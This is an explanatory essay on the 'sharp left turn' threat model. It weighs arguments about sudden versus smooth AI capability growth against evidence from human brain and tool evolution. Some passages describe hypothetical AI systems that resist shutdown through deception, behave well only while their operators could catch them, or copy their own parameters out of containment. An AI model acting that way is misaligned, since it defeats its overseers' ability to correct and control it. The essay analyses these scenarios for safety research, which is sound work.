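# The Sharp Left Turn: Will AI Capabilities Grow Smoothly or Suddenly, and What Does Human Evolution Show?

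## What the sharp left turn claims

The sharp left turn is a scenario in AI safety research in which an AI system becomes capable in many fields beyond its training, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it does not carry over to those fields. Methods that worked on earlier systems also stop working in this scenario. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named the scenario in 2022. The AI Alignment Forum's entry *Sharp Left Turn* gives a similar definition and lists a dozen posts on the subject.

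Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, traces the idea to a passage in *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. He also reviews replies to it, including Quintin Pope's argument that evolution provides no evidence for such a turn and Beren Millidge's argument that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities. Soares and Yudkowsky have since written a book together. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they believe that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

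Generalisation means performing well on tasks or in domains that training did not cover. Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its developers intend, including in situations that its training did not cover, so a system can pass every test and still not be aligned. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do most of the intellectual work humans can, across domains. Researchers differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, focuses on a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

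Developers train such systems mainly by gradient descent, in which a program measures the error in a neural network's output and adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce it. Developers don't write the skills or goals in by hand, and they learn what the system does largely by testing it, so its behaviour outside the tests is especially important here.

### Soares's argument

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) sketches the sharp left turn, though he says he is not very happy with the sketch. It starts from a guess that at some point one team will train a system that generalises far enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, so well that it threatens the whole world more or less single-handedly. The system probably won't need training for its most skilled feats. Soares points out that humans reached the Moon even though evolution had not selected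 them for rocket engineering.

In his account, the system's alignment proves shallow at the same moment. He bases this on evolution too. Natural selection favoured the spread of genes, but humans invented contraception once they could reason about such things.

He illustrates the failure with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and other simulations. The systems pursue objectives that the staff describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and they learn not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for limiting side effects. They also answer moral questions as well as any other kind. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system goes through the sharp left turn. It still avoids the error of convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, because that training taught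 it to be accurate. But its training to accept shutdown stops working, and it begins to resist shutdown, using deception when that helps.

Soares explains the difference by arguing that systems learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many kinds of training, so their abilities converge on what he calls an "attractor well". He argues that nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards those of its developers.

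One of the first commenters on the post doubted that good science and the coherent pursuit of goals would emerge at the same time, even if they share a deep structure. Someone before the industrial revolution could have reasoned that matter and energy are fundamentally the same, that people would soon command superhuman amounts of energy, and that they would therefore soon create superhuman amounts of matter. The premise is true, but the conclusion is false because making even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy. An AI might likewise do superhuman science well before it pursues any goal coherently enough to fight being switched off, and Soares's sketch doesn't establish which would come first.

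Soares says in a footnote that the turn involves intelligence general enough to be dangerous, the sort that humans have and chimpanzees lack. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own code and gets better at rewriting it each time, is one way to take the turn, but the scenario does not depend on it. Humans are far more capable than other animals even though they don't understand or control their own minds well enough to redesign them. Evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research therefore bears on only one route to the turn.

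Another footnote responds to the complaint that the view is unfalsifiable. Soares says that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine it, as could seeing AI systems pass certain capability thresholds without a turn. He does not name the thresholds and only hopes to recognise them when they come. A full superintelligence that never took the turn would also convince him, but too late to be useful. He says in advance that language models doing well on moral questions will not reassure him. He concedes that people who are sceptical now will probably stay so until it is too late, since most of the advance evidence he expects is already in. This makes the view a poor prediction, as he more or less admits, because without a named threshold a believer and a sceptic can watch the same systems improve for years without either having to change their mind.

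### The objection about rivals

Soares also says he often hears critics argue that a larger actor, such as a state, will have a somewhat worse AI before a small team has one that can master biotechnology and engineering well enough to kill everyone. They expect the existence of this worse AI to prevent any one system from taking control of the future.

He answers by pointing to humans. In the only real example of intelligence being developed, he says, natural selection produced *Homo sapiens*, and the new species suddenly sped up the growth of capabilities across the whole ecosystem. With machines, humans far outperform other animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

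The answer works better against one part of the objection than another. The critics assume that an actor slightly behind can still hold the leader back. The human case is a fair warning against that, since chimpanzees are close relatives of humans but have no control over human affairs. The critics also assume that the leader will have close rivals, and here the precedent helps Soares less, because his kink lies between humans and other animals. Two AI developers who hire from the same pool of researchers and study each other's products may be more like two human tribes.

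Soares then lists the usual replies to his answer and argues against none of them:

- Natural selection was not a very intelligent optimiser. If that is the difference that matters, engineers who can look ahead may build the intermediate systems that evolution skipped.
- Humans may not have stood so sharply above the evolutionary trend. This disputes the historical fact itself.
- The power that let humans beat the rest of the ecosystem may have been culture and nothing more. An AI would then arise inside a culture that already has libraries, laboratories and armies, and could not repeat the feat against it.

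Instead of rebutting the critics, he remarks that people who deny a hard problem exists are sure not to tackle it. That is a reason to investigate whether the problem exists, but it isn't evidence that the critics are wrong.

The commenter who doubted the timing also asked whether raising a child counts as a "real example of intelligence being developed". If it does, there are billions of examples, and they look nothing like a sudden break with the past. The commenter added that any alignment method that works will exploit some difference between evolution and AI development. We cannot identify those methods by pointing at humans without explaining how the two processes are alike and how they differ.

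### The claims taken apart

Soares's post combines several claims. *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) separates them and marks two as optional, though they would raise the risk if true. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, later compared the claims with the "consensus" threat model, a more widely shared account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and judged that the consensus model needs only some of them.

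| Claim | Content | In the 2022 list | In the consensus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capabilities generalise far, to many domains | Core | Needed |
| 1a | Capabilities in different domains generalise at the same time | Optional | Not needed |
| 1b | They do so in a discrete transition, not continuously | Optional | Not needed |
| 2 | Alignment techniques that worked before fail during the transition | Core | Probably a weaker version |
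| 3 | Humans cannot intervene to prevent the transition or align it | Core | Needed |

Claim 1 matters because nobody is going to train an AI directly to disempower humanity. A system could do it only by applying skills it learned for other purposes, with no tuning for the new domain. Krakovna and her co-authors suggest that this could happen if a system did much of its learning outside gradient descent, for instance by writing notes to itself, just as human culture grows outside genetic evolution and much faster. For claim 1b, they propose a capability overhang, in which one missing skill holds back abilities already present. A reader of their post observed that the human case shows only that minds of this kind are possible, whereas the threat model depends on developers being likely to find and build one.

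The strong form of Claim 2 is that aligning the new system requires qualitatively different techniques, because the system either gets its abilities from something the old techniques didn't address or reaches a qualitatively higher level by the same means. The weaker version, used in the consensus model, is that some techniques fail on more powerful systems. For example, a method of inspecting a network's internals might miss deceptive reasoning. Claim 3 could come true if people don't notice the transition, because it happens too fast or they aren't paying attention, or if they notice it but don't find a remedy in time.

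The threat thus does not require suddenness. Showing that AI abilities always rise gradually would refute claim 1b and weaken one path to claim 3. Claim 1 would stand, and developers might still see the trouble coming and fail to fix it. Soares's wording on suddenness varies. He writes that the AI's capabilities "leap forward", which suggests a break in the curve, but also that humans "kinked" the ecosystem's curves, which suggests a bend.

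### Jumps, kinks and smooth growth

A jump is a sudden change in the level of a capability curve. A kink is a sudden change in its slope without a jump. Smooth growth has neither, though it may accelerate. The invented scores below show each pattern over eight equally spaced readings.

| Pattern | Scores | Gain from one reading to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 | 2 throughout |
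| Smooth acceleration | 10, 11, 13, 16, 20, 25, 31, 38 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Kink | 10, 12, 14, 16, 22, 28, 34, 40 | 2 until the fourth reading, 6 afterwards |
| Jump | 10, 12, 14, 16, 30, 32, 34, 36 | 2, except for a single gain of 14 |

The last three series end at nearly the same height but give an observer very different amounts of warning. With smooth acceleration, the observer can see by the fourth reading that the gains are growing. With the kink, nothing looks unusual until the fifth reading, and the observer then has three more readings to react before the score reaches 40. With the jump, most of the change is over by the time anyone can measure it.

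Real data rarely fit one pattern so neatly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several candidate curves on four measures of AI progress. One was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for ordinary language models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Using two lines allows for both a jump and a kink, meaning a sudden change in slope. On three of the measures, the two lines predicted later results best, and they implied both a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Yet on any single measure, several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. With only a few dozen models released over a few years, a kink is hard to tell apart from smooth acceleration.

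### The choice of axes

Whether a curve has a kink also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Suppose an AI system's score rises by 2 points each time its developer doubles the computing power used in training. The developer doubles it once a year for three years, and then three times a year. The scores plotted by year are the kink series in the table, but plotted against the number of doublings they form a straight line. Both charts are correct. The chart by year matters to a government that needs time to pass a law, and the chart by doublings to an engineer who wants to predict the next model.

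Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, with no large jumps relative to those inputs. They make no such assumption about calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could multiply within months, and capabilities could leap in that time while staying on trend relative to effort. A footnote adds that a drastic enough acceleration relative to the inputs would also count as a jump, even if the curve had no break. The assumption allows some surprises, provided that they are rare, stay within a narrow skill, and do not take a model from complete incapacity to reliable performance in one step. Soares's scenario, in which one system masters several sciences at once, is well outside those limits.

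Their safety plan depends on this assumption, because developers can test each generation of systems and prepare for the next few steps only if the size of those steps is foreseeable. If the steps come faster, they expect AI to do much of the safety work as well, so that the thought given to each step stays roughly in proportion. That works only if developers spend the extra labour on safety and can trust the systems that supply it, and Soares expects that trust to fail.

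The vertical axis causes as much trouble, because a test score and an effect on the world can change by very different amounts. Take an AI that gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, with independent errors. It completes a hundred-step job without a mistake in about 0.6% of attempts. That figure rises to 13% at 98% accuracy per step, 37% at 99%, and 61% at 99.5%. A gain of four and a half points on a test of single steps therefore turns a useless system into a useful one for an employer. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, the measure people ultimately care about is often the effect on the world, and nobody can be sure of predicting that from test scores.

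Whether progress looks smooth or sudden can depend on the units. If the longest task an AI can handle grows from 1 minute to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 at regular intervals, its progress is accelerating when measured in minutes but constant when measured in doublings. Test scores have no natural unit like the minute, so they usually show which of two models is better more reliably than they show by how much.

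Soares's examples all concern effects: airspeed, altitude, cargo, and the power to reshape the world. Shah and colleagues' evidence for continuity in AI comes largely from averages over many tests. A smooth average is weaker evidence against Soares than it may look, because the effects could still arrive suddenly. But his measures are also limited as evidence about minds, because they can jump when minds have hardly changed. The altitude record rose sharply when people built balloons and aircraft, though people had much the same brains in 1700, when none of them could fly.

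## Theoretical arguments for a threshold and for continuity

The idea that AI might cross a threshold is much older than the sharp left turn. Shah and colleagues recount that in 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good thought a "mechanical brain" would probably not be really useful until it was near a critical size. He thought the world would then go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. Today's language models are already useful, which counts against Good's version unless they are close to the critical size. Later writers have tried to identify what machines below the threshold lack.

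### A core of general reasoning

Soares looks for a threshold in reasoning itself, which he describes as an "attractor well" in his 2022 post. A system that plays games and a system that predicts chemical reactions both do better if they weigh evidence properly and plan ahead. Soares thinks a simple logical structure underlies these skills, much as a few laws of arithmetic underlie every fact about pooling bags of apples and sharing them out. That would also explain how natural selection could produce general intelligence without foresight.

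In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that when a system has a false belief, it makes wrong predictions, and gradient descent corrects the belief. Prediction errors also expose faults in how the system forms beliefs. This wouldn't be enough for a threshold, since training can correct mistakes only about things that come up in training. Yudkowsky therefore adds that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated minds work, and why general intelligence exists rather than just many unrelated special-purpose solutions. He thinks that core took humans to the Moon.

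School arithmetic shows how a core like this could produce a threshold. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another. A pupil who memorises a thousand answers a day progresses steadily and needs more than two years, while one who learns long multiplication can attempt any of them the same afternoon, and longer numbers as well. But the second pupil still makes mistakes and needs practice to become reliable. If a problem takes 15 small steps and the pupil gets each one right 90% of the time, only about a fifth of the answers are correct. At 99% per step, 86% are correct.

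The existence of a core doesn't imply that its effects are sudden. Neither does the metaphor of a well, which gives a direction of travel but no speed. Soares remarks that humans aren't very lawful reasoners in an absolute sense, and that a system needn't fall far into the well to do impressive things. He means this as a warning that the distance is short, but it also implies that a mind can be partway in, and I see nothing in the argument that rules out AI systems spending years there.

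### Capability overhang

The capability overhang that Krakovna and her co-authors propose requires only one missing skill that holds back the others, not a core of intelligence. One candidate is lasting memory. A model that could store what it learned would accumulate knowledge until it reached a critical point, and the safety methods developers tried before then would have appeared to work. Another is situational awareness, meaning that a model understands that it is an AI and how its developers train and use it. It could then plan with abilities it already had. Training might also find a general way of learning that replaces separate rules of thumb for each field. Or an explanation of how to reason step by step might let a model do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it once needed for a day's worth.

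They compare the effect to prompting, in which a few worked examples in a model's input bring out an ability the model already has, without changing its parameters. Safety training works by changing parameters, so it would have no opportunity to act on a transition of this kind.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has applied the argument to the commercial value of models. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) calls continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, a huge bottleneck. He hired a person to rewrite his transcripts, though a model could technically do it, because the model could not learn his preferences over time. He predicted a huge discontinuity in the value of models once somebody solved this problem. He has since come to expect gradual progress on it, like the improvement in models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

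His change of mind points to a weakness in the overhang argument, which requires the missing skill to arrive late and more or less whole. If poor memory were limiting sales of otherwise capable AI systems, developers would put their best people on memory and release each partial improvement as they made it. An overhang is more likely where nobody has recognised what is missing, or where a partial solution is useless.

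### Christiano's case for continuity

The best-known argument for continuity is in *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. "Takeoff" is the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the post revisited older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson and added new ones.

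Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve growth at six times the ordinary pace. In a fast takeoff, growth might go from 3% a year to 3,000% without a sustained period at 30%.

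The argument for continuity is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one. That system would already transform the world, since it would bring almost as much economic growth and military power. The most powerful system would therefore arrive in a world that earlier systems had already changed, and other people would own some of those earlier systems. This is the general form of the objection about rivals that Soares often hears.

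Christiano answers most proposals for a fast takeoff by arguing that weaker systems will come first. He expects an AI to improve itself slowly before a stronger one does so quickly, and somebody to train a smaller model before a huge one does something remarkable. There may be a threshold beyond which a system can learn anything given enough time, but he expects AI to cross it long before AI can transform anything. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception to his argument. He thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees is the best argument against it, though a weak analogy. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

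### How small improvements have large effects

In a written discussion in 2021, Yudkowsky went through the post passage by passage and then debated it with Christiano. He mostly grants the first step, because people can always find some precursor when they look back, but he rejects the second. He argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, its builders had a pile that was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aircraft, but not prototypes that flew 80% slower. He also asks where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and has a tenth of Amazon's market value.

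These examples show that small technical gaps can have large effects. Yudkowsky picked them to make his point, so they don't show how often this happens. The Amazon example also involves competition, in which a slightly better firm can take most of a market.

The arithmetic of the hundred-step job applies to jobs of any length. If an AI gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the job, it finishes the job with probability *p*ⁿ. It finishes half the time when *p*ⁿ = 0.5, or *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. For small error rates, this length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step.

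| Success per step | 100-step job | 1,000-step job | Length of job it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

When an AI's success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, it can finish jobs ten times as long half the time. An employer with 1,000-step jobs sees the AI go from finishing none of them to finishing more than a third.

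That supports Yudkowsky, but the same formula also gives Christiano some support. To go from 10% success on a long job to 90%, the AI must cut its error rate per step about 22-fold, however long the job is. That takes more than four years if the error rate halves once a year, and about a year and a half if it halves three times a year. Jobs also differ in length, so the AI becomes useful for short ones well before long ones. The rise could therefore look sudden to one employer but be fairly gradual across the economy.

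Real AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, roughly fit the formula. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human could explain why agents succeeded less often on longer tasks in a research-engineering suite. Ord later corrected this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Agents probably become less likely to fail as a task goes on, so they do better on long tasks than a constant rate implies and worse on short ones. If that pattern persists as agents improve, their success rate on any given task will rise more gradually than the table suggests.

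The formula also leaves out error correction. An agent that makes one mistake in a hundred steps but learns to catch nine mistakes out of ten has an effective error rate of one in a thousand. That skill alone would let it complete jobs ten times as long in every field where the skill worked, which is the kind of overhang that Krakovna and her co-authors have in mind.

Yudkowsky also argues that incentives could make an AI's behaviour change suddenly even if its ability to hide what it is doing improves gradually. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave, because they would catch it, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything. An AI slightly worse at hiding would give no visible warning of the change. This argument assumes that the AI already has aims it wants to conceal, so it can't help to show that alignment fails in the first place.

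He also expects regulation and bureaucracy to limit the effects of weaker systems. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if design was never the main delay. He therefore expects the economy to grow by around 5% a year until an AI ends the world, without output first doubling over four years. This is a problem for Christiano's definition, which measures adoption as well as ability. Slow regulators could make Christiano's forecast fail even if AI's abilities rose smoothly.

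Yudkowsky concedes that gradient descent, which developers now use to build AI, can learn many shallow patterns from enormous amounts of data and so cover many fields without much depth. He accepts that this partly fits the path Christiano expects. They disagree about whether such systems will transform the economy before somebody finds the deeper core.

### Google DeepMind's four claims

Shah and colleagues have to plan for this transition as well as predict it. They assume that progress is approximately continuous relative to inputs, not calendar time, so it could still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar point about Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but still dangerous to ski down.

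They defend the assumption with four claims. The first is that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve, which they support with the historical record and an explanation. Thousands of researchers divide a big problem into many smaller ones. Where progress on one part can substitute for progress on another, the total gain is the sum of the gains on each part, and lucky breaks average out. If 100 independent parts each gain 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the total gain averages 100 points with a standard deviation of only 10. Where a system needs all the parts, the unsolved ones still limit it after one is solved. Researchers also tend to solve the easiest problems early, so single insights with huge effects become harder to find.

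Shah and colleagues next claim that general capabilities have risen without large jumps so far. They cite Gadre and co-authors, who predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point using a twentieth of its computing power. They also cite Owen, who extrapolated scores on broad tests through a tenfold increase in computing power with errors of up to 20 points. Owen's result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a score forecast at 60 could turn out to be 40 or 80.

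They also claim that sudden gains on narrow tasks are uncommon and almost never take a model from guessing to above 90% in one step. They found only a few exceptions, and the two they describe each followed a roughly tenfold increase in computing power.

Their last claim is that no specific proposal for a future jump seems likely. They take threshold effects most seriously, and accept that some level of coherent reasoning might unlock qualitatively different abilities "all at once". But they reply that other fields also have thresholds and still seldom see jumps, which relies on their first claim. Soares and Yudkowsky think intelligence differs from other technologies in this respect. A base rate from other technologies cannot settle whether they are right, though they still need to explain why intelligence would be different.

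Shah and colleagues acknowledge in their safety plan that a new AI paradigm might progress at a completely different rate, and that even within the present one, a new training technique might suddenly improve on the old ones. They also note that many academic studies change a model's size while keeping the software around it fixed, so these studies can miss jumps from better ways of using a model. They worry that users might find such a method after release. A model that had passed its safety tests could then gain abilities that the tests never covered, and many people would have access to them at once.

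If approximate continuity is false, developers can no longer prepare for each step in advance, as they plan to do, for example, by improving misuse detection before models become much better at hacking and strengthening containment before a model can copy its own parameters to an outside computer. Larger surprises would require wider safety margins, and Shah and colleagues accept that with no predictability, adequate protection would cost too much to be feasible. Developers could still monitor an AI and restrict its access as if it were an untrusted employee, but they would have designed those controls for a weaker system.

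### Telling the two pictures apart

The overhang argument and DeepMind's argument about parts that need each other both start with a missing skill that holds back the rest. They differ in how many skills are missing. Supplying one skill changes little if four others are still missing, but if it was the only one missing, the system can now use all the skills that depended on it.

In a hypothetical example, 100 skills are each worth one point, and ten of them mature with each new generation of models. The table gives the total score over ten generations when the skills work independently, and when some or all of them also need a shared skill such as memory.

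| What the skills need | Scores over ten generations |
|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 |
| All need a shared skill, which arrives complete in generation 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 80, 90, 100 |
| Half need a shared skill, which arrives complete in generation 8 | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 80, 90, 100 |
| All need a shared skill, which arrives in five equal stages from generation 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 24, 42, 64, 90, 100 |

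If the independent skills matured at random times, the gains would vary around ten, but a gain of 80 would be virtually impossible. With a shared skill, the size of the jump depends on how many other skills it was holding back and how completely it arrives. In the last row, a single bottleneck held back all 100 skills, yet the result is a few generations of unusually fast progress rather than a jump.

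The third row is the most troubling for a forecaster because its scores rise in a straight line for seven generations and then jump. A developer who extrapolated the line would predict a score of 40 for generation 8, but the actual score is 80. A smooth record of total scores therefore can't rule out an overhang, so the evidence has to come from scores on the separate skills.

Simultaneous gains in many fields hint at an overhang, but larger models often improve at many things together without one. Shah and colleagues cite work by Ruan and co-authors on eight standard tests, in which the main factor behind the scores rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of computing power. An overhang would produce gains that are both simultaneous and abrupt, and that remain abrupt when developers test models at closely spaced sizes. Giving partial credit also helps developers detect gradual progress.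 If each generation of models gets closer to the answer on a task it still fails, or the success rate rises from one in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred, the skill is developing visibly.

The most direct test is to supply the missing skill. A person could keep notes for a model with poor memory and hand it the relevant ones before each task. If its scores then rose sharply in law, chemistry and programming alike, poor memory had been holding back all three, whereas a rise in only one field would mean the limitation was specific to that field. Researchers could also take memory away from a model that has it and see how many of its abilities fail. Both experiments require someone to have guessed what the shared skill is, so neither can test for an overhang in the most dangerous case, when nobody has identified that skill.

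## How sudden the human rise was

Soares's answer to the objection about rivals assumes that capabilities suddenly began to grow faster with *Homo sapiens*. That claim covers several histories, because brains, tools, language and machines each changed at their own pace. Our species emerged about 300,000 years ago, according to *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*. If its arrival caused a sudden rise, growth should have sped up around that date.

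### Brain size

Hominins are humans and the extinct species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports that the earliest hominins had brains of around 350 ml, and that the average for *Homo sapiens* peaked at 1,499 ml in the late Old Stone Age. Brains grew fourfold over some seven million years and have shrunk a little since. Anthropologists have long argued about whether the growth was steady or came in steps.

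Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found that brain size increased in steps. He merged 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils, averaged them in blocks of 100,000 years and tested which stretches differed from random change. Brains hardly grew from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, paused until about 700,000 years ago and then grew again almost to the present. Depending on the stretch he tested, the last phase of growth could have begun as early as 1.1 million years ago or as late as 400,000 years ago.

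Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found no such steps. They point out that average brain size can rise because brains grow within each species or because larger-brained species replace smaller-brained ones, and that earlier studies had not separated the two. They compared each of 285 fossils with the average for its own species, and the species with one another, allowing for body mass and evolutionary relationships. Many fossils have an uncertain date, body mass or species, so the team repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data. Brains grew gradually within species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. Splits of one species into two did not predict larger brains.

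These results conflict less than they seem to. Gingerich measured raw brain volume and treated the fossils as one broad lineage, so a change in which species left the most fossils could look like a step in brain size. Püschel and colleagues measured volume relative to body mass, but 184 of their fossils had no body-mass estimate, so they drew one at random from the range for the species. That could hide a link between brain and body size within a species, but it is unlikely to have created growth over time. Both studies found relatively fast growth in the last several hundred thousand years. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) also found that models with accelerating growth fitted the hominin data better than models without acceleration.

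Even this fast growth in brain size was very slow by everyday standards. Gingerich's long-term trend is about 52% per million years, or roughly 0.001% per 25-year generation. Brain size could change much more than that from one generation to the next, but most of those changes cancelled out.

Nobody is sure why hominin brains grew. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) built a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without any direct selection for larger brains. In the model, brains grow because their size is genetically linked to the development of egg follicles in the ovaries. The link appears only under certain conditions, including a difficult environment and, apparently, culture that accumulates. If he is right, culture may have come before much of the brain growth that people usually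 think caused it.

### Neuron counts

Human brains might also be built differently from those of other primates. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) reviewed cell counts that her laboratory made by breaking brain tissue down into a uniform mixture. Among primates, a brain with ten times as many neurons as another weighs about 11 times as much, while among rodents it weighs about 35 times as much because the neurons get larger as they become more numerous.

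The primate rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a 1.5 kg brain, and the human brain has about 86 billion. A rodent brain of that weight would have 12 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the human figure is much less certain than people assume and could be from 61 to 99 billion. Even 99 billion would be only 6% above the prediction. The human cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of our thinking, has 16 billion neurons, fewer than the 25 billion the primate rule predicts.

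These counts are good evidence against a sudden change in how neurons are packed into the human brain. They don't show how the neurons connect or how quickly brains in the human lineage grew along the primate curve. Herculano-Houzel also allows for a threshold in what brains can do. Humans have roughly three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas have roughly three times as many as baboons, but she doesn't expect the two differences to bring equal gains in ability. Neurons work in combination, so tripling their number could add much more ability to a brain that is already large.

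A large total number of neurons is not enough either. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The rest of the elephant's brain had about 6 billion, compared with about 17 billion outside the cerebellum in humans. Brain size is also an unreliable guide among hominins. *Homo floresiensis* was about a metre tall and lived on an Indonesian island between roughly 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. Its brain was about 430 ml, similar to a great ape's, but *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that it made sophisticated tools.

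### Stone tools

Many animals learn habits from one another. In cumulative culture, each generation also improves on what it inherits, until the result is beyond what one individual could invent. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for when stone tools passed that limit.

The researchers measured complexity by counting the steps in each toolmaking method. *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* explains that they recorded which of 33 possible techniques a method uses, so striking a stone a hundred times in the same way adds no complexity. For comparison, they used tools made by other primates, by people who had never worked stone, and by random flaking, which ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) puts at one to six steps.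 The table combines figures from the ASU article with those in Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*.

| Period | Steps in hominin toolmaking | Compared with the limit of six |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 | Below it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 | Slightly above it at most |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | Up to three times as high |

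The top of the range rose by three steps between the first two periods and by 11 in the last. This looks like a kink, though the bottom of the range hardly moved because hominins kept making simple tools too. Some of the change may come from sampling, since recent periods have left more sites and archaeologists are more likely to find an unusually complex tool when they examine more of them.

In his earlier doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022), Paige compared about 1,200 collections of tools and concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about two million years ago. He found the date of any later speed-up uncertain. He had asked when tools became too complex for random flaking to produce them, and the later paper used a stricter test. So 600,000 years ago is a date for clearly complex stone tools, and cumulative culture may have begun earlier. The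 anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets or wooden structures could be older still, but they would have rotted away.

Other evidence supports a date in roughly this period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes experiments in which modern people tried to learn ancient toolmaking methods. Many methods from about 750,000 to 125,000 years ago were difficult or impossible to learn alone or just by watching. Some of the tools had several parts, such as a stone point glued to a wooden shaft.

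Before that, hominins made stone tools for a very long time with little improvement. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between dated sites of the Oldowan, an early African tradition of simple flaked tools, long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the skill. Preserving the skill was evidently not enough to start rapid improvement.

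This evidence fits poorly with Soares's argument, because tool complexity began rising faster about 300,000 years before *Homo sapiens* appeared. Neanderthal tools became more complex too. They took nine to 13 steps to make, and some were more complex than the blades *Homo sapiens* was making at the time. Neanderthals had large brains and cumulative culture, but they died out about 40,000 years ago without transforming the ecosystem.

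### The "human revolution"

A sudden change could still have come later, within our own species. The archaeologist Richard Klein argued that fully modern behaviour appeared only about 50,000 years ago, long after modern anatomy, and he suspected that a genetic change in the brain had caused it. In Europe, art, ornaments and finely made bone tools became common quite abruptly around that time.

Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed this view in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000), arguing that archaeologists had mistaken the arrival of modern humans in Europe for the origin of modern behaviour. They found that blades, pigments, bone tools and the long-distance transport of materials had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at different times and places rather than all together.

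More recent evidence makes a single change in the brain look even less likely. *The acheulean handaxe* reports that many signs of modern behaviour appeared at several African sites between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago, disappeared between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and later returned at different times. A genetic upgrade around 100,000 years ago could explain why these behaviours appeared, but it can't easily explain why people gave them up. Martins and Boeckx (2019) write in *Language evolution and complexity considerations* that the idea of a "Great Leap Forward" has lost its appeal as evidence has grown that *Homo sapiens* evolved in many groups and many steps.

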